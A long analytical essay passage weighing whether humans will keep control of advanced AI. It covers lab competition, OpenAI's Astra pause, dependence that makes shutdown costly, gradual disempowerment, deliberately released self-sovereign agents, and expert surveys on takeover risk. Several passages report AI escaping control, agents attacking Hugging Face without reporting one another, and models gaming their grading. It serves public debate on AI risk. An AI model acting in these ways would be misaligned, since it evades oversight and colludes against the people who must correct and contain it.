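The two sides disagree mainly because they imagine different opponents. Vermeer's rogue AI can reroute internet traffic and adapt to whatever people do, whereas most of the September critics had in mind agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. A simple model helps to show why this matters. Suppose the defenders' best AI is *L* months ahead of the escaped one and finds each software flaw that much earlier. An organisation that takes *P* months to repair a flaw will have closed it in time only if

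$$P<L$$

A company that repairs flaws within a month is fairly safe from an escaped AI that is a year behind the most capable model, but a hospital that takes two years is not. If the escaped AI is the most capable model, *L* is zero or negative, and repairing known flaws is not enough to protect anyone.

Recent evidence on *P* is mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes many of the computer outages of November 2026 to organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. It also notes that, by some measures, destructive attacks had fallen in recent months. Large companies have the money and staff to keep up, but many smaller organisations and public agencies may not fix their systems in time. Some large organisations are also behind, since hackers had recently broken into the CIA, the FBI and the US Air Force.

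## Why people might not use the controls they have

People don't always use a fix as soon as they have it. For example, a hospital that takes two years to repair a known software flaw usually has the repair available for most of that time. The fifth controllability assumption is that someone will have both the authority and the will to stop a dangerous AI in time. The will may be missing even where the law is clear. People might hold back because a competitor would overtake them, because they had come to depend on the system, or because they thought it made better decisions than they did. Some people also want AI to be independent and would help it escape.

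### Competition between developers

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered such worries with the usual reason for continuing: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

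A simple model explains why companies might all continue although each would prefer that all of them stopped. Suppose each of *n* companies gains *B* by continuing, and adds a small probability *r* of a disaster that would cost every company *D*. A company that considers only itself continues if *B* is greater than *rD*. If they all continue, each faces about *n* times that risk, so they would do better to stop together whenever

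$$rD<B<nrD$$

Suppose, for illustration, that five companies can each gain 5 by continuing, and that each one that continues adds a 2% risk of a disaster in which every company loses 100. Continuing adds only 2 to a company's own expected loss, so each has a reason to do it. But if all five continue, each gains 5 and faces an expected loss of about 10. A company that put the risk from its own system at 10% would do worse by continuing, whatever the others did. Competition is therefore most dangerous while the risk still looks small, or while the companies disagree about it and the least worried one sets the pace.

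ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown. Five companies could in principle reach an agreement, and Pachocki has called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across labs and countries. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts that the companies' appeals for restraint are sincere. He pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

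### What OpenAI did in August 2026

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, that if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, the company would pause development at its own expense until it had worked out further safeguards. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such a level in a forthcoming model called Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

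Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on 18 August, and the new security measures would add an average of 20% to the computing cost of some training. OpenAI therefore kept its promise despite the expense.

At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper dated the change to the end of July, before OpenAI's warning about Astra, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes clear. Some retellings reverse the order, implying that the company issued the warning and then got rid of the people responsible for such warnings.

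OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologized for the first version of its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article.

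In both accounts, senior specialists take charge of separate risks, so the dispute is mostly about whether a team still exists around them. This arrangement could work well, because specialists who work beside the engineers may act on a warning that a central team would only file. But it could also leave nobody with a clear duty to stop a release.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning. The framework allows this because it requires OpenAI to add safeguards to such a model, not to abandon it. But the episode is evidence only that a company will delay a release by a few weeks. OpenAI also wrote the policy, decided when the model had crossed the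 threshold and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. A company can change such a policy too, as Anthropic did when it dropped autonomous replication from one of its thresholds.

### Dependence that makes shutdown expensive

People who rely on a system lose something by stopping it, even when the alarm turns out to be real. If *K* is the cost of switching it off and *H* is the harm it would do if the alarm were real and they left it on, stopping makes sense only when the probability *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

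$$p>\frac{K}{H}$$

Suppose an AI system would cause $1 billion in harm if an alarm about it is real and nobody switches it off. If switching it off costs $10 million, a 1% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify doing so. If hospitals and banks rely on the system and an outage would cost $300 million, the chance has to exceed 30%. Early alarms are usually ambiguous, like the one in June that OpenAI's staff decided did not justify stopping an evaluation. A higher threshold therefore means that people will act later.

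OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported. No customer depended on that model, but when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, one customer sued within eleven days. Developers also depend on their own models. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), so if Anthropic distrusted Claude, it would have to do without the model that writes most of its code while it investigated.

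Still, Anthropic did switch those models off in June, and its customers could turn to other companies' models. Dependence on AI in general is much harder to escape than dependence on one AI. A hospital that can change suppliers in an afternoon keeps *K* low for each supplier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, and that people lose their influence permanently only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring it. For example, a city that depends on AI to run its water system could recover if its engineers could still run the system by hand.

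### Gradual disempowerment

Competition and dependence might together end human control without any AI escaping or seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and called the process gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes more capable than human experts.

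The argument begins with why institutions serve people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. People can strike, refuse to fight, resign or stop buying, which gives them influence even where they have no vote. If AI did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI profits and would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Companies that had replaced their workers could spend some of the savings on lobbying and advertising in favour of further replacement. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch, including arguments about whether to trust AI.

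Officials might always be able to switch the AI systems off. A minister could still reject an AI-drafted budget, but would have no staff able to write another and would face rivals whose AI-drafted budgets worked well. The legislature would keep voting, but its votes would affect less and less.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete against teams of humans and AIs before they compete against autonomous agents. If so, a team whose work reflected human values less faithfully could still win because it was cheaper.

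In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that losing wages does not mean losing wealth. People would still own the companies and the chips, and could have AIs invest the income for them. If AIs earned their own money, governments could tax it heavily. Most people might lose their influence this way, but the owners would keep theirs, so power would become extremely concentrated among humans.

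Davidson thinks the AIs would probably have to be misaligned for presidents and chief executives to lose control as well. If the AIs were aligned, leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and there are few enough leaders that they could agree on a response. If the loss of power were slow, people would also have time to understand it and respond. Davidson guesses that a world where all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

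Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides what it collects or how the government spends the money. The comparison only partly helps them, because kings did not lose their powers through a slow, unnoticed drift. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne. Parliament also wanted the power it took, whereas the gradual story doesn't require anyone to want it.

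Jedlička criticises the story for leaving out opposition. In the story, feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious conflict. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive, and thinks their resistance could slow, divert or reverse the trend. Davidson and Jedlička both assume that people will see what is happening in time. That may be difficult because, as Moon and Boudreaux (2026) point out in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, there is no accepted measure of how much collective control people have lost. According to several theories, beyond some threshold people would no longer have the skills and institutions to take decisions back.

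### One ruler or none

If humans lost their sovereignty through gradual disempowerment, the most natural result would be thousands of AI systems working for different ministries and firms, with nobody governing the whole. None of these systems would be a globally sovereign actor, because none could impose its decisions on the others.

A single AI could still produce the same loss. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare might find it rational to leave people with formal authority but no real power. People would be just as healthy and rich afterwards, so the agent's measure of welfare would hardly change. This could happen on a large scale if most governments ran copies of one model that shared this tendency. But the copies would have to coordinate across rival states to become one ruler, and competition between those states, which drives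 gradual disempowerment, would tend to prevent that. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a much better argument that human control will fail than that a single AI will become sovereign.

### The dispute of November 2026

People might also hand over decisions willingly. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees reason that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and that refusing to hand over other decisions might likewise become irrational or even unethical.

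Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected it welcomed it. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

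Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) and called AI governance "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thought its freedom to build its own successors might need limits.

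Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei did not address his own remarks from February, when he said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse.

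None of these executives publicly proposed that AI should govern, and all of them had a commercial reason to reassure the public. Anthropic had held its IPO a week earlier. The harder problem is that governing consists largely of tasks, so an agency that lets AI decide every benefit claim, inspection and tax audit has handed over much of its governing, even if no one ever voted for that.

The comparison with cars also has limits. People agree on what a crash is, can count crashes, and can take a bad car off the road, but they don't agree on what counts as good government. Davidson thinks refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are selfish and often incompetent. Even if he is right, people could let such an AI decide a great deal while keeping the power to dismiss it. The AI would become sovereign only if they gave up that power or could no longer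 use it.

### Releasing agents on purpose

Controls inside companies do not stop people who want AI to be free of control. Ball says that some of the people he met who plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents regard it as performance art, while others fanatically believe that computation is only mathematics and can never be unsafe. Both groups are more extreme than the mainstream supporters of open AI, who argue that spreading powerful systems widely is safer than confining them to a few companies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the dispute over that argument.

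Ball's account is one person's report of private conversations, but developers have already built agents with their own wallets, and a single determined group could be enough to release one. A released agent might not survive, because it would still have to pay for its computers.

### Ball's case for admitting lawful agents

Ball opposes a full ban on self-sovereign agents because he thinks they are inevitable. He compares such a ban to the War on Drugs, since agents that could not earn money legally would turn to crime. He would give every agent a persistent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Most agents' identifiers would lead to a responsible human, and the rest would be registered as self-sovereign. Authorities could then freeze the assets of agents that broke the law and bar them from the legitimate economy, while law-abiding agents kept trading.

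Ball would keep anonymous speech for humans but not anonymous access to large-scale computing. He would also make it hard for self-sovereign agents to buy houses or operate machinery. In one version of the plan, enough crimes by copies of one model would get every self-sovereign copy blacklisted. Ball hopes this would encourage AIs that do research to align their successors well. It might also encourage copies to conceal one another's crimes, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not report one another even without that incentive.

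Ball now works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) describes the team's aim as working out how a free society can preserve individual rights and agency. He doubts that the American government could build the identity system alone, or that the public would trust it to do so.

The obvious objection to this plan is that it gives up the control it is meant to protect, because a lawful agent could openly rent machines, save money and pay for more copies. A ban would at least make these things harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar objection to its own scheme, in which AIs would act through legal entities called A-corps that have human owners. It argues that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, and that human owners would have little reason to let an AI spend the entity's assets on its private goals, but Ball's self-sovereign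 agents would have no such owner.

The case for a register depends largely on whether he is right that these agents are inevitable. If a ban would only drive them underground, a register gives people information about them and a registration to withhold. But if a ban could keep them few and poor, admitting them would give up a useful control. Dependence would also weaken the register, as it would any other off switch, because blacklisting an agent that thousands of businesses relied on would hurt those businesses too.

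## What experts expect and how far to trust them

Ball's view that self-sovereign agents are inevitable is a forecast, like most claims about AI taking power. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so any probability has to come from people's judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists individual guesses at p(doom), the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and they range from 0% to almost 100%.

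### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind this spread. Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. So the two groups disagree about the argument's second premise, that agents will have reason to seek power, and about whether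 a system will accept correction. Overall, 51% agreed that such drives would emerge, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

The clusters are only tendencies. About 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least about a fifth must have thought both.

Respondents who were familiar with safety research were more likely to hold the agent view. 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew it, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew the term, 15% agreed that people can always turn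 an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about it. When Field asked participants to read one of four short texts, chosen at random, their opinions barely changed, even when the text argued for taking the danger seriously. Some people, such as Thorstad, know the arguments very well and still reject them.

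### Surveys that ask for a probability

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest sizeable survey with a direct question about loss of control, though it covers national security rather than AI research. Of the 350 people invited through professional networks, 111 took part between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 87% of the participants had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

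Most of the same people put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who held both this view and the typical view on loss of control would expect fewer than one in 33 losses of control to end in extinction. These people may well have been picturing something much milder than a takeover, since an agent that paid for its own server by writing blog posts would also be outside human control.

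People recruited through such networks may be unusually interested in AI risk, as the researchers acknowledge, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk, supported the survey. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author overstates the results by calling respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought people were more likely to keep control. But the estimates might have been higher if respondents had known about the July attack, which Hugging Face disclosed the day after the survey closed.

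AI researchers gave lower probabilities in October 2023, though for a more drastic outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, about 15% of those contacted. Asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which a minority of very high answers pulled up. A different random group answered the same question with human inability to control AI specified as the cause, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a specific case of the first and cannot be more likely, so a question's wording can affect the answers as much as the respondents' opinions do.

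Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the survey's framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominated the sample, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had given the subject little thought.

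*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did not ask for probabilities. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the invitations. Asked which one thing worried them most, only 3% of respondents named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. This result does not contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about jobs.

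The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent estimates, which a panel of experts gave in May and June 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates do not cover an AI taking over every government without killing anyone.

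### What 24 experts thought the law could do

In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked experts about remedies instead. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds of a Delphi study, in which panel members can revise their answers after seeing one another's.

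The panel thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. It ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions last. By the final round, the panel had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures. This is probably partly because the strictest measures need a government to impose them, and the panel thought the federal government unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. The format may also have contributed, because an optimist who reads 23 other people's objections is likely to find a new one. Panel members can also converge simply because they dislike standing out.

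This is evidence for the fourth premise, that human control points will fail, and especially for doubts that anyone will act in time. But the panel met about 16 months before the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two leading models within hours. The experts were judging a comprehensive law and the letter was a single improvised order, but it suggests that what is politically feasible can change quickly after a scare.

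### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within 6 to 12 months, large numbers of AI agents acting together might be capable of seizing control of the internet. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that he meant this could happen unless companies devoted more time to safeguards, a condition that many retellings omit. He was describing what agents might be able to do and proposing a plan to prevent it. His claim concerns the third and fourth premises. Control of the internet would be an enormous step towards power over governments, but a government could still have soldiers, prisons and the ability to cut the power.

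Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company was "trying its best" (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

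Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a much higher estimate, a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman (2026) records this condition in a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The estimate is about what would happen by default, although it concerns extinction rather than rule by AI. The overall chance could be lower. For example, it would be 35% if there were a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and either would remove the danger completely.

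Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, comes closest to the argument's conclusion. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. His reason is about the models' motives. He argues that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This supports the second premise, and the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is good evidence for it. Christiano's argument does not explain how a system that games its grading would defeat a state.

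Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The employees' doubts are valuable evidence on the fourth premise because they have seen systems that outside experts have not. But "many" does not tell us what share of staff had these doubts, and a model can be too dangerous to release without being able to escape human control or rule the world.

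### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether ability brings power, and several security experts consider an escape by the largest models unrealistic.

I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in a 1965 essay. Klainerman, a mathematician who questions the claims of doom, notes that Good's claim about it depended on the machine remaining sufficiently controllable. The essay therefore can't be cited as a prediction that people will lose control.

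The journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. He worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. His first point conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, and even if he is right, an AI that valued humanity might still decide to govern it. His second point is stronger because it applies to AI rule as well as extinction. But it depends on those other AIs staying loyal, and the agents in the July attack mostly joined in when they found one another.

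### Escape, takeover and extinction

People who give a p(doom) often mean different things by it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Christiano's own estimates vary widely with the outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him at about 50%, but his 2023 post, *My views on “doom”*, gives a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

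| Judgement | Premises it mainly addresses | How it could come true without a globally sovereign AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field: 51% expect self-preservation and control drives | 2 | The AIs have the drives, but people can still stop them |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 33% for AI outside human control | 3 and 4 | Self-sovereign agents survive at the margins of the economy |
| Grace and colleagues: 5% for extinction or disempowerment | All five, if one AI is the cause | Many AIs displace people and none of them rules |
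| Amodei: agents might be able to take over the internet | 3 and 4 | Governments recover it, or the agents never take it |
| Hubinger: over 10% for extinction | None directly | A disaster kills everyone before any AI rules |
| Christiano: high risk of takeover | All five | Several AIs share power |
| Axios: staff doubt that models are safe to release | 4 | The companies keep the models contained or fix them |

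### Past forecasts, money and selection

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

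This record strengthens the first premise, that developers will build highly capable agents, and is a reason to distrust anyone who relies on slow progress. It is almost no help in identifying who is good at predicting takeovers, since a person who correctly predicts results on a mathematics test can still be wrong about armies. Even the dates that experts give for human-level AI are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median in one series of surveys moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, and that a change in how the question described full automation shifted the median by about 69 years.

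Financial interests make the testimony on both sides harder to judge. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and it may benefit from strict rules if they hurt smaller rivals more. But such warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation, and employees who want training to stop are arguing against their employer's business. Companies that sell AI benefit when the public is calm, while organisations that campaign against its risks raise money more easily when the public is worried.

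Selection bias is harder to correct for. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of the 2023 extinction question, ten times the AI researchers' figure. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded", which brings the question closer to asking about the default, but people who attend such an event are hardly typical either.

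*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI scientists in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. The staff may know better because they work with unreleased models. They may also have joined those companies because they already expected explosive growth. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes without seeing the models.
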